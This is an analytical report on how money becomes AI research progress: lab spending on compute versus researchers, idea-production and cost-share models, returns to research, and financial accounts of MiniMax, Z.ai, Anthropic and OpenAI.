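# Money as an input to machine learning progress: funding levels and the division between hardware and researchers

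## What research money buys

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people build programs by training them on data instead of writing the rules by hand. AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the largest of these programs. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *The finances of AI*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. A laboratory's money improves its systems only through what it buys, mainly computing, researchers, data and ideas.

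### The direct inputs

Compute is the amount of calculation a laboratory does or has available. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Training a model for longer on more chips generally makes it more capable. Researchers also use chips to test new methods before relying on them.

Researchers, here including engineers, develop methods and get them working. Much of what they achieve is greater algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a laboratory can match last year's model with a third of the operations, its algorithmic efficiency has tripled. On one measure in the paper, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell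 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Finding such improvements takes both ingenuity and experiments, and experiments use chips, so it is hard to separate the researchers' contribution from the hardware's.

Models learn from data, some of which is free text from the web. Laboratories also buy licenses from publishers and pay people to write or grade examples. They use existing models to generate synthetic data too, which uses chip time rather than incurring fees, so the expense falls under the computing budget.

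It is harder to say how far money buys ideas, because a laboratory gets many of them for free. Ideas spread through published papers, openly released models and staff who change jobs, and Epoch AI has pointed out that they travel from poor laboratories to rich ones as well as the reverse. Copying still costs money. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), two Chinese companies with ample opportunity to learn from the American leaders, spend much more on experiments than on the final training of their models. Someone else paid to develop the ideas that a laboratory gets for free, so its own accounts will understate the money behind its progress.

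### Money as a second-order input

Money affects machine learning progress only through the other inputs it buys. A billion dollars can do a lot or rather little, depending on what a laboratory buys, what it pays, and how long delivery takes.

Computing normally gets cheaper because each generation of chips does more operations per dollar, but prices can also rise sharply within a year. In 2026, spot prices for compute (what a customer pays to rent chips at short notice) rose more than 40% from their February low, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. A laboratory renting at those prices on a fixed budget would have got almost 30% fewer chip-hours than at the February low.

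Research spending and research effort can grow at different rates because input prices change. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate growth in research effort by subtracting growth in input prices from growth in spending. Their measure of effort is an index that combines researchers, the compute they experiment with, and the AI systems that work alongside them. The calculation requires an input price index, a measure of the average price change of everything research money buys. They note that no ready-made index fits, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not. Our World in Data met the same difficulty when charting AI investment for *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, and after some debate chose the US consumer price index. That adjustment shows what else the money could have bought, but not how many chips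 or researchers it did buy.

Even well-funded laboratories may have to wait for compute. In April 2026 the newsletter Tech Brew (2026) reported that some of the best-funded companies in the industry were rationing it. OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora partly to free up capacity, and Anthropic was metering customers' use during peak hours on weekdays. A single laboratory can get around a shortage by outbidding others. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's supply of compute by taking a larger share of it, but Epoch AI argues that once they hold much more of the total, their growth will depend on how fast the world makes chips. So an extra billion may buy more chips for one laboratory, but it would mostly raise chip prices if every laboratory had it.

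### One dollar inside a laboratory

Renting an H100, the Nvidia chip on which much AI training ran in 2024, cost about $2 an hour, the figure Epoch AI used to estimate OpenAI's spending for that year. A dollar therefore bought half an hour, in which the chip could theoretically do about 1.8 quintillion operations (a quintillion is a one with eighteen zeros). Chips never reach this peak in practice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that the main phase of training gets 15 to 35% of it, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6 quintillion operations. Experiments tend to get less, because chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail and people stop to debug.

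A laboratory divides its chips between R&D compute, which it uses to develop models, and serving compute, which it uses to run finished models for customers. Chip time spent serving customers is unavailable for research, although it earns some of the money for next year's research. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, laboratories would rather not see serving take an ever larger share, since that would amount to admitting that training better models was no longer worth the investment.

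R&D compute is divided between final training runs, which produce released models, and experimental compute, which is everything else: trial runs at various scales, the generation of synthetic data, and whole models that the company never releases. The quoted cost of training a famous model often covers only the final run. Denain and Wu found that final runs took up a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies they could examine (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai). A competitor who already knows which experiments worked could therefore, in principle, reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

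Research money also pays for a newer use of computing called research inference, which means running AI models that do research work inside the laboratory, such as agents that write code or set up experiments. It is technically similar to serving models to customers, except that the users are the laboratory's own research staff. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate input and found no public data on its share of spending. Accounts that divide computing only into training and inference leave it unclear where this work belongs.

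Money spent on researchers instead of hardware may go to salaries or company shares, and it is difficult to trace further without some accounting.

### A few terms from the accounts

Operating costs are the costs of running a business over a given period, such as wages, electricity and rent on chips. Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last for years. A company that buys such an asset pays for it at the start but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. If a company bought $10 billion of chips and expected them to last five years, its accounts would show $2 billion of depreciation a year.

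Two laboratories with the same chips can report very different capital and operating costs, depending on whether they build or rent their data centers. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center takes $38 billion of capital expenditure before it opens and then $0.9 billion a year to operate. A laboratory that builds one has to find the $38 billion early, while a laboratory that rents the same capacity pays over time and books the rent as an operating cost.

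In 2024 OpenAI owned hardly any chips and rented computing power from cloud companies, but its cost figures still need interpretation. Press reports put its research compute at $1 billion, with the cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it estimated that OpenAI had actually incurred $2 billion in 2024. A guess of three years would have given $3 billion.

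Stock-based compensation is pay in the form of company shares. The company records it as a cost although it pays no cash, and existing shareholders bear that cost because each of their shares becomes a smaller fraction of the company. Leaving it out would understate the cost of researchers relative to chips. Epoch AI includes it when breaking down company spending, but excludes financing costs and changes in the paper value of liabilities.

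Choices about which expenses to count can turn a loss into a profit. For the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion under US accounting rules. Excluding stock-based compensation, non-cash charitable gifts and settlement costs, it had an adjusted operating profit of $4.1 billion, as 吕 (2026) reported in *Anthropic更新招股书* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was about $42 billion, but Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, explains that roughly $34 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rise in value of financing that could convert into Anthropic shares. Because that charge did not pay for chips or researchers, the operating loss of a little over $8 billion is a much better guide to research inputs.

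Headlines also tend to conflate money raised, money committed and money spent, which can differ widely. Anthropic, for example, had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, Mowshowitz (2026) reckons in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to 吕, the company had committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026. It spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026.

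Some spending commitments are firmer than others. About four fifths of the $518 billion that Almazora reported in September was payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, but some $214 billion of the later total of $895 billion could be terminated or depended on conditions, such as a partner finding its own financing or a site being ready. A forecaster who counted the $895 billion as research funding would get the timing wrong, and also the purpose, since part of that capacity will serve customers.

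### Who pays

Investors are the obvious source of funding. They buy shares or make loans that they can later convert into shares. But a sale of shares does not always bring money into a laboratory. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers both new shares sold by the company and existing shares sold by their holders, and the company receives nothing from the holders' sales.

Lenders have become important because chips and buildings can serve as collateral. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company created for the purpose. The company buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt. Broadcom, a supplier that gains from the sale, guarantees most of the debt. The lenders release the money in about sixteen stages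 as the racks arrive, so the amount committed is well above the amount paid out.

Some suppliers also invest in the laboratories that buy from them. Almazora notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each invest in Anthropic, buy from it, provide it with cloud computing, distribute its products and compete with it. The chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply it with computing capacity. Some of what a laboratory raises from such a company goes back to that company as payment for chips, so adding the investment to the supplier's sales would count those dollars twice.

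Customers now bring in far more money than would have seemed plausible a few years ago. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though the company slipped back into an operating loss. Revenue explains how Anthropic could spend so much and still have most of its investors' money. It also creates a feedback loop, which Cunningham and colleagues include in their models. Better AI models earn more, and the earnings pay for more compute and data, which help make the next AI models better.

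Some laboratories are funded by a parent company. Google funds Google DeepMind, and Meta funds its Superintelligence Labs. Outsiders can see the parent's total spending but not how much of it goes to the laboratory. Epoch AI could only estimate that DeepMind had computing power equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025.

Governments also fund research through grants, university posts and public computing centers, and their role was once more visible. *Funding of AI Research*, a page last updated in 2017 by the forecasting project AI Impacts, compares the budget of the US National Science Foundation division closest to AI with startup investment. The division's budget was just under $200 million a year and growing by about 9% annually, while startup investment was about $5 billion and growing by around 50%.

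### Funding as a forecasting tool

AI Impacts gave two reasons for collecting these figures. Funding is an input to progress, so it may help predict progress. It can also indicate what investors expect, which is useful even to someone who doubts that the money itself will do much. *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* relies on the first reason. It argues that AI should be expected to keep becoming more powerful, because the field moved quickly on small budgets and corporate investment in 2021 was about thirty times its 2013 level.

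The two uses interfere with each other, however. If investors put money where they already expect progress, funding and progress will rise together even where the money made little difference, and a forecaster who treats the whole correlation as causal will overestimate the effect of additional funding. Evidence is therefore needed on whether funding limits progress or whether laboratories would run short of chips, people or ideas anyway. Evidence is also needed on how laboratories divide their money between computing and staff, since that determines what an extra dollar buys. The remaining question is how well anyone outside the laboratories knows the amounts.

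## Theory: how spending becomes research effort

Economists have a standard model of how research effort improves a technology, and several groups have applied it to AI. A forecaster who starts from a laboratory's budget has to estimate how much research effort it buys, and then how much progress that effort produces.

### The idea-production model

The model comes from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). Many growth models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster indefinitely, which did not fit the history of the industrialized countries. In Jones's version, steady percentage growth requires a research effort that keeps rising, so long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows and supplies new researchers.

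Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the model like this:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of the technology, which for Cunningham and colleagues is algorithmic efficiency. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures what a laboratory gains by doing more research at once. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, the growth rate less than doubles, usually because teams duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

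The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further gains become as the technology improves. If β is zero, they don't become harder. If β and λ are both 1, a laboratory whose algorithms have become three times as efficient needs three times the effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares research to fishing in a pond where each fish is harder to catch than the last. But old ideas can also make researchers more productive, so β reflects the net of the two effects.

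Computer chips show how strong the net effect can be. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, or roughly 35% growth a year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that the research effort behind this steady growth had risen 18-fold since 1971.

A laboratory that held its research effort constant would still make progress, but at a falling percentage rate. If λ and β are both 1 and efficiency had been tripling every year, efficiency would grow 2.1-fold in the first year after effort stopped growing, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

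### Why cost shares equal elasticities

Nobody can observe research effort directly, and people and chip-hours need weights before they can be added together. Cunningham and colleagues take the weights from the laboratory's spending.

The argument uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more compute raises research effort by 0.6%, the elasticity of effort with respect to compute is 0.6.

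Now take a laboratory that wants a certain amount of effort at the lowest possible cost. If its last dollar on chips added more effort than its last dollar on staff, it could move a dollar from staff to chips and come out ahead. It has no reason to stop until the last dollar adds the same everywhere. At that point each input's price is proportional to its marginal product, meaning the extra effort from one more unit:

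price = μ × marginal product

The multiplier μ (mu) is the cost of one more unit of effort, and it is the same for every input. Multiplying both sides by the quantity of the input turns the price into spending:

spending on the input = μ × marginal product × quantity

The next step is to add this up over all the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles effort. Under that assumption, a theorem of Euler's guarantees that marginal product times quantity, summed over the inputs, equals total effort R. Total spending is therefore μ × R. Dividing the spending on one input by total spending cancels μ:

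cost share = marginal product × quantity ÷ R

The right-hand side is the elasticity of effort with respect to the input. Increasing the input by 1% raises effort by the input's marginal product times 1% of its quantity, and dividing by R gives that gain as a fraction of effort.

Assuming constant returns is only slightly restrictive here, because effort is an index with an arbitrary scale, and λ already allows for doubled effort producing less than twice as many discoveries.

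In a hypothetical case where the equality fails, a laboratory spends 70% of its budget on compute and 30% on researchers, although both elasticities are 0.5. If it moves 1% of its total budget from compute to researchers, it has 1.4% less compute and 3.3% more researchers. The loss of compute lowers research effort by 0.7%, and the additional researchers raise it by 1.7%. The original division was therefore inefficient, because the laboratory now gets almost 1% more effort for the same money.

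### Two ways to measure the growth of effort

Once the elasticities are known, effort growth is an average of the growth of the inputs, weighted by spending:

effort growth = compute share × compute growth + staff share × staff growth

Research inference would add a third term. This version requires data on quantities, which outsiders often lack.

The other version is the subtraction from the previous section. It works because spending on an input is its price times its quantity, so spending growth is price growth plus quantity growth. Averaged over the inputs, the quantity part is effort growth, which leaves:

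effort growth = spending growth − input price growth

For large changes, the growth rates in both formulas must be natural logarithms of growth factors, because multiplying growth factors is equivalent to adding their logarithms. For example, a tripling counts as ln 3, or about 1.10.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory triples its research spending in a year, while the price of compute falls by 30% and pay per researcher rises by 50%. If 70% of the spending goes to compute, the price index is 0.7^0.7 × 1.5^0.3, or about 0.88. Input prices have fallen by 12% on average, so research effort grows by a factor of 3 ÷ 0.88, or about 3.4. If only 30% goes to compute, the index is 0.7^0.3 × 1.5^0.7, or about 1.19. Input prices have risen by 19% on average, so effort grows by a factor of about 2.5.

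Counting quantities gives the same answer. If the division of spending stays the same, the laboratory gets 4.3 times the compute and twice the researchers. With weights of 0.7 on compute and 0.3 on researchers, the combined increase is a factor of 4.3^0.7 × 2^0.3, or about 3.4.

An outsider who knew this laboratory's exact budget and both price changes, but not how it divided spending between hardware and researchers, could still be wrong about effort by more than a third. The error also compounds. After three such years, effort would have grown about 40-fold in the compute-heavy laboratory and 16-fold in the other.

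Bloom and colleagues used a simpler index. They divided research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. With the invented figures, effort would double however the laboratory divided its budget. This method counts the contribution of cheaper chips as higher research productivity instead of more effort. A forecaster can use either index, as long as they use the same one to estimate past returns and to project future effort.

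*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies publish the share of their research and development spending that goes to compute. It rates this as highly feasible because companies already track such spending for budgets and taxes. The paper predicts that the share will rise as AI systems take over work from people. If it does, chip prices will have more weight in the index and salaries less.

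### Replacing one input with another

Cost shares are good weights for small changes, but they can mislead when one input grows a great deal and the others don't. A laboratory with a hundred times the chips and the same staff may struggle to use them. How much it gains depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily one input replaces another. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

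Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort with a function in which σ is constant:

R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is research labor, and γ (gamma) sets the weight of compute. The formula would divide by zero at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. In that case, the shares of spending on compute and labor stay constant regardless of prices.

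Suppose a laboratory spends half its money on each input and then gets more compute with no extra researchers. The function gives these increases in effort:

| Elasticity of substitution | Compute ×2 | Compute ×10 | Compute ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 1.46 times | 4.3 times | 30 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.33 times | 1.8 times | just under 2 times |
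| 0 (fixed proportions) | no gain | no gain | no gain |

The first three cases hardly differ when the number of chips doubles, but they differ enormously when it grows a hundredfold. At σ = 0.5, effort could never more than double, however many chips were added. The table would look the same if researchers were added to a fixed stock of chips.

The gain from adding compute or staff also depends on how a laboratory already divides its spending. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a laboratory that spends 70% of its budget on compute gets 62% more research effort by doubling its compute, but only 23% more by doubling its staff.

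Substitution also determines how a laboratory divides its spending as chips get cheaper. In the hypothetical example above, pay rose 2.1-fold relative to the price of compute. Starting from a 70% share for compute, a cost-minimizing laboratory would end the year at 83% if σ were 2 and at 61% if σ were 0.5. Its research effort would have grown 3.6-fold in the first case and 3.3-fold in the second, so a year of ordinary price changes affects the division of spending much more than the research. Whitfill and Wu used this kind of shift to estimate σ, and got either 2.58 or roughly zero depending on how they modeled experiments.

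Some forecasts change little when researchers are included in the model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of this time horizon if experimental compute is the only research input, and reduces it by about 45% if researchers are added in a Cobb-Douglas function. Adding researchers makes little difference partly because compute enters the model twice, through experiments and through training itself.

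### The return to research

The idea-production model also leads to a simple measure of what effort achieves. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, R^λ ÷ A^β has to stay constant. The top and bottom of the fraction must then grow equally fast, so λ times effort growth equals β times efficiency growth. Rearranging gives the return to research:

efficiency growth ÷ effort growth = λ ÷ β

If the return to research effort is 1, a laboratory that wants to triple its algorithmic efficiency every year has to triple its effort every year. If the return is 2, it has to multiply its effort by 1.7 each year, and if the return is 0.5, by nine. The return can be high even where ideas are getting much harder to find. According to Bloom and colleagues, chip density grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%. These rates imply a return of about 5.

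Cunningham and colleagues put the return for AI at roughly 1. They took efficiency growth from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. They also used estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and treated both as tripling. Research effort then triples too, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

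This calculation works without data on how laboratories divide their spending only because both inputs are assumed to grow at the same rate. If staff had doubled while chips grew 3.3-fold, the return would be 1.05 with 70% of spending on compute and 1.3 with 30%. The proxies are also rough, because total staff includes people who do no research and one laboratory's experiments may not grow at the same rate as all AI chips.

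The estimate of efficiency growth matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues list figures from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If effort triples each year, these figures imply a return between 0.4 and 2.1.

They also left research inference out of the growth of effort, reasoning that it was probably small when Ho and colleagues made their estimate. It may no longer be small, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inference averaged 5% of research spending (an invented figure) in a year when it grew 100-fold and the other inputs tripled, effort would grow 3.6-fold instead of threefold. The same tripling of efficiency would then imply a return of 0.86.

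Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used a different method and got a similar central figure of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He measured efficiency mainly by the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, rather than to train it, and measured effort by staff growth alone. His staff figures mostly cover the time since late 2022, but his main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025, so the agreement between the two central figures, both near 1, is weaker confirmation than it appears.

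A return of 1 has attracted attention because it would separate accelerating progress from fading progress if AI systems did all the research. More efficient algorithms would then supply more AI researchers, who would find further improvements. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain that progress would speed up by itself with a return above 1 and fade with a return below it. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, all with wide intervals.

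Those estimates are a poor guide to what a bigger budget would do. Chan and colleagues count only labor as an input, because they want to know what happens when the stock of compute stays roughly constant. That should give a lower return than counting everything a budget buys. But the historical data come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would bias the estimated return upward. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training phase, which biases the estimated return downward.

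### Testing the assumptions

Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth to measure the return to research works best when both rates have been steady for a while. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and effort growth suddenly jumps from threefold to ninefold a year. The measured return immediately drops from 1 to 0.5 because efficiency growth has not yet responded, even though research is no less productive. A year later, the measured return is back to 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues consider steady growth a reasonable description of the past but do not expect it to hold if AI systems start to accelerate research strongly.

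Erdil and colleagues, who call this division the "naive method", recommend it only for rough estimates. It can mislead badly when λ is small. In the extreme case where effort has no effect, efficiency may still improve over time while budgets happen to be rising, and the division will still produce a plausible-looking return. They found this possibility hard to rule out, because in many of the areas where people have tried to fit the model, no measure of research input explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect.

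An input's cost share equals its elasticity only if the laboratory can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. If chips are rationed, the cost share of compute understates its elasticity. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory spends half its research budget on chips and would pay double the listed price for more, but can't get them. Its last dollar on chips then adds twice as much effort as its last dollar on staff. The elasticity of compute is therefore two thirds, so 10% more chips would raise effort by 6.7%, rather than the 5% implied by the cost share of one half. Long contracts can cause the opposite error, because a laboratory may have to pay for chips it no longer wants, which makes the cost share of compute too high.

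Cunningham and colleagues reply that cost shares remain informative even when laboratories don't minimize costs perfectly, because they reflect what the firm believes about the value of each input. This is a good answer if a laboratory chose freely and misjudged, but only a partial one if its chips were rationed, because its managers may believe that chips are worth far more than they were able to spend on them. In that case, the cost share of compute is a lower bound on its elasticity.

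Erdil and colleagues note that doubling the spending in a field may not double the real research input, because the extra demand pushes prices up. A price index corrects for this if it uses the prices that laboratories actually paid, but it doesn't correct for a very large buyer holding back to avoid raising prices. If hiring one more researcher at a higher salary means raising everyone else's pay, that researcher costs the laboratory much more than the salary, so it will stop hiring earlier than the cost-share argument assumes.

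Whitfill and Wu note that the chip market is uncompetitive because Nvidia holds a large share of it. A high markup does not by itself invalidate the equality, since a laboratory can still minimize its costs at the price it faces. It does make rental rates a less reliable measure of the price of compute for companies that buy their chips, though Whitfill and Wu cite evidence that rental and purchase prices give fairly similar results.

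Salaries are even harder to interpret, because higher pay may buy better researchers. In the invented example, pay per researcher rose by 50%, and the index treated all of it as inflation. If the whole increase reflected better researchers, the laboratory with 30% of its spending on compute would have increased its effort 3.3-fold instead of 2.5-fold. Bloom and colleagues consider spending a useful measure partly because less talented recruits earn less and so add less to the total.

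Tadepalli objects to putting all researchers on one scale because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible. His own model divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do, and treats the tasks as complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If AI systems could do half the tasks, unlimited compute for running them would raise research output to about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If they could do nine tenths, output would rise to several hundred times the human-only level.

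## Company accounts: how laboratories divide spending between computing and staff

The weights in the theory come from how a laboratory divides its spending, and its accounts are the obvious place to find that division. Outsiders had access to very few such accounts until 2026. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed financial documents before they sold shares to the public in January of that year. Anthropic filed publicly in October, and journalists have obtained totals for OpenAI.

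These sources differ a lot in quality. MiniMax's listing document breaks down the company's research costs by type since 2022. Epoch AI extracted similar categories from Z.ai's document and based an estimate for Anthropic on press reports of what the company expected in December 2025. Sacra (2026), a firm that researches private companies, has since summarized the main lines of Anthropic's filing in a company profile. The OpenAI figures come from the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times confirmed them independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*.

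| Company and period | Total costs | R&D compute | Serving compute | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $283m | $142m | $38m | $50m | Company's listing document |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312m | $183m | $9m | $72m | Listing document, compiled by Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7bn (probably too low) | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | Part of a $2.9bn remainder | Press reports, compiled by Epoch AI |
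| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $34.5bn | Part of $18.8bn for all compute and infrastructure | Part of the same $18.8bn | Part of a $15.7bn remainder | Company's filing, summarized by Sacra |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34bn | Part of $19bn for research and development | Not separate | Not separate | Press reports, confirmed by a second outlet |

The totals include the cost of serving customers but leave out financing costs and changes in the paper value of liabilities. Anthropic's total for 2026 is its revenue plus its operating loss.

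For each dollar of staff costs, MiniMax spent $2.80 on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $2.50. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic would have spent at least $1.40 in 2025. This is a minimum because the figures combine staff costs with all its other non-compute spending. OpenAI's ratio can't be calculated from its totals.

### Research staff and everyone else

The ratio of computing to staff spending in research should exclude pay for salespeople, lawyers and accountants. MiniMax is the only company in the table whose figures allow this, because it reports pay separately for research, sales, administration and running its products. Its research staff cost $34.9 million in the first nine months of 2025, including share awards, or 69% of its total staff costs. MiniMax spent $4.10 on R&D compute per dollar of research staff pay, compared with $2.80 per dollar of pay for all staff.

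If research staff accounted for the same fraction of pay at Z.ai as at MiniMax, which is only a guess, counting only their pay would raise Z.ai's ratio of compute spending to staff pay from 2.5 to 3.7. Compute would then make up 79% of Z.ai's combined spending on compute and researchers, close to MiniMax's 80%. A forecaster who counted all staff would get 72% for Z.ai and 74% for MiniMax. This would modestly understate the weight on compute, but the error in the weight on researchers would be proportionally larger, at 26% instead of 20% for MiniMax.

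Epoch AI's breakdown shows MiniMax's total costs as $314 million, but the company's four operating cost lines (cost of sales, marketing, administration and research) add up to $283 million. The difference almost exactly matches the $31.2 million that MiniMax earned from interest, investments and similar sources, so Epoch AI appears to have counted this income as a cost. R&D compute was therefore about half of MiniMax's costs, not 45%. The ratio of compute to staff is unaffected, since neither figure depends on the total.

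Total costs are a poor denominator for research compute, because the share can rise when other spending falls, even if the company buys no more computing. MiniMax spent $84.9 million promoting its products in 2024, nearly twice what it paid its research staff, and then cut that spending sharply. R&D compute rose from 44% of its total costs in 2024 to 50% in the first nine months of 2025, partly because it advertised less.

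In other respects MiniMax's accounts are unusually easy to interpret. The company rents its computing from cloud providers, and its property and equipment, worth $1.1 million in September 2025, consists of office fittings and equipment. Its computing costs therefore appear in the accounts when it uses the chips, without any assumption about how long a chip lasts. The research figure covers model training, experiments with model designs, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes. The cost of computing for serving models appears separately, under cost of sales. The rent also pays for the cloud providers' electricity, buildings, technicians and profit, so "compute" here includes more than chips.

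MiniMax records stock options at their estimated value on the day it grants them and spreads that cost over the period in which employees earn them. Options added $6.3 million to the $28.5 million of other research pay. Without them, the ratio of R&D compute spending to research staff spending would be 5.0 instead of 4.1. The grant-day value is a reasonable measure of what MiniMax decided to spend on a recruit, but it can differ greatly from what the recruit eventually receives. MiniMax's valuation rose rapidly over these years, so its employees' options presumably gained a great deal of value that never appeared as a staff cost.

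MiniMax's accounts show little research spending on data. Any data licenses or paid annotation charged to research would have to be among the travel, professional fees, outsourced technical services and miscellaneous costs, which together made up 1.7% of research spending in the first nine months of 2025.

### From salaries to chips

MiniMax's accounts start in 2022, when it had no revenue and its research budget was only $10.6 million. More than half of that went on people. The balance then shifted quickly:

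| MiniMax | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4.1m | $47.2m | $140.6m | $142.4m |
| Research staff, with share awards | $5.5m | $20.5m | $45.1m | $34.9m |
| R&D compute per dollar of research staff | $0.75 | $2.30 | $3.12 | $4.08 |
| Serving compute | none | $4.1m | $26.0m | $38.0m |

Between 2022 and 2024, MiniMax's research pay grew eightfold and its spending on R&D compute grew 34-fold. Some of this shift toward compute reflects the company's age rather than a change in how AI research works, because a young company has to hire people before it can use a large cluster. But the shift continued after the start-up phase. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent 38% more on R&D compute than in the same months of 2024, while research pay rose only 5%, entirely because of share awards.

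The average division of spending can be a poor guide to where new money goes. In the first nine months of 2025, compute made up 80% of MiniMax's spending on compute and research staff, but it accounted for 96% of the $41 million increase over the year before. If the increase had been split 80 to 20, spending on research staff would have risen by about $8 million, rather than the actual $1.6 million.

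MiniMax says its research and development (R&D) has become more efficient, because research spending has grown more slowly than revenue. Its spending on R&D compute fell from more than 13 times revenue in 2023 to 2.7 times in the first nine months of 2025. The ratio fell because revenue had started from almost nothing, even though the company was spending far more on compute than before. It has little to do with how much progress each dollar of research produced.

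MiniMax's research and development spending has accelerated since then. It was $252.8 million in 2025, and the company attributed the increase mainly to computing for training, in results carried by the Malaysian newspaper Kosmo. In the first half of 2026 it reached $296.9 million, according to *MiniMax H1 2026 earnings analysis* (2026). Together with the listing document, these figures imply spending of about $56 million in the third quarter of 2025, $72 million in the fourth, and an average of $148 million a quarter in early 2026. Research costs had more than doubled in a year, but MiniMax again emphasized that they had grown more slowly than revenue.

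Extending the 96% figure to this much larger increase would be risky. A company can add chip-hours within weeks if a cloud provider has them, but recruiting good researchers takes longer, so compute may take most of the money at first and pay may catch up later.

### Anthropic's missing billions

Anthropic operates on a scale about a hundred times larger, and the evidence on how it divides its spending is correspondingly more frustrating.

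Epoch AI based its estimates of Anthropic's 2025 spending on reports that the company expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of $9.7 billion. The same reports put the cost of training models at $4.1 billion, all of which Epoch AI counted as R&D compute. They also put gross margin at 40%, so the direct costs of serving customers were 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. That left $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls the Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

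Almazora, citing the filing, reported an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025. Adding revenue of $4.6 billion gives total costs of at least $12.6 billion, almost $3 billion more than Epoch AI's estimate.

The missing costs were more likely in pay, share awards or other expenses than in compute. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, including about $2 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra. Epoch AI's two compute figures imply that it spent another $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is plausible because it falls between the third-quarter figure and the roughly $3.4 billion spent in the first quarter of 2026. One likely reason for the gap is that the reported loss was EBITDA, which is measured before interest, taxes and depreciation, and companies often leave share awards out of such measures too.

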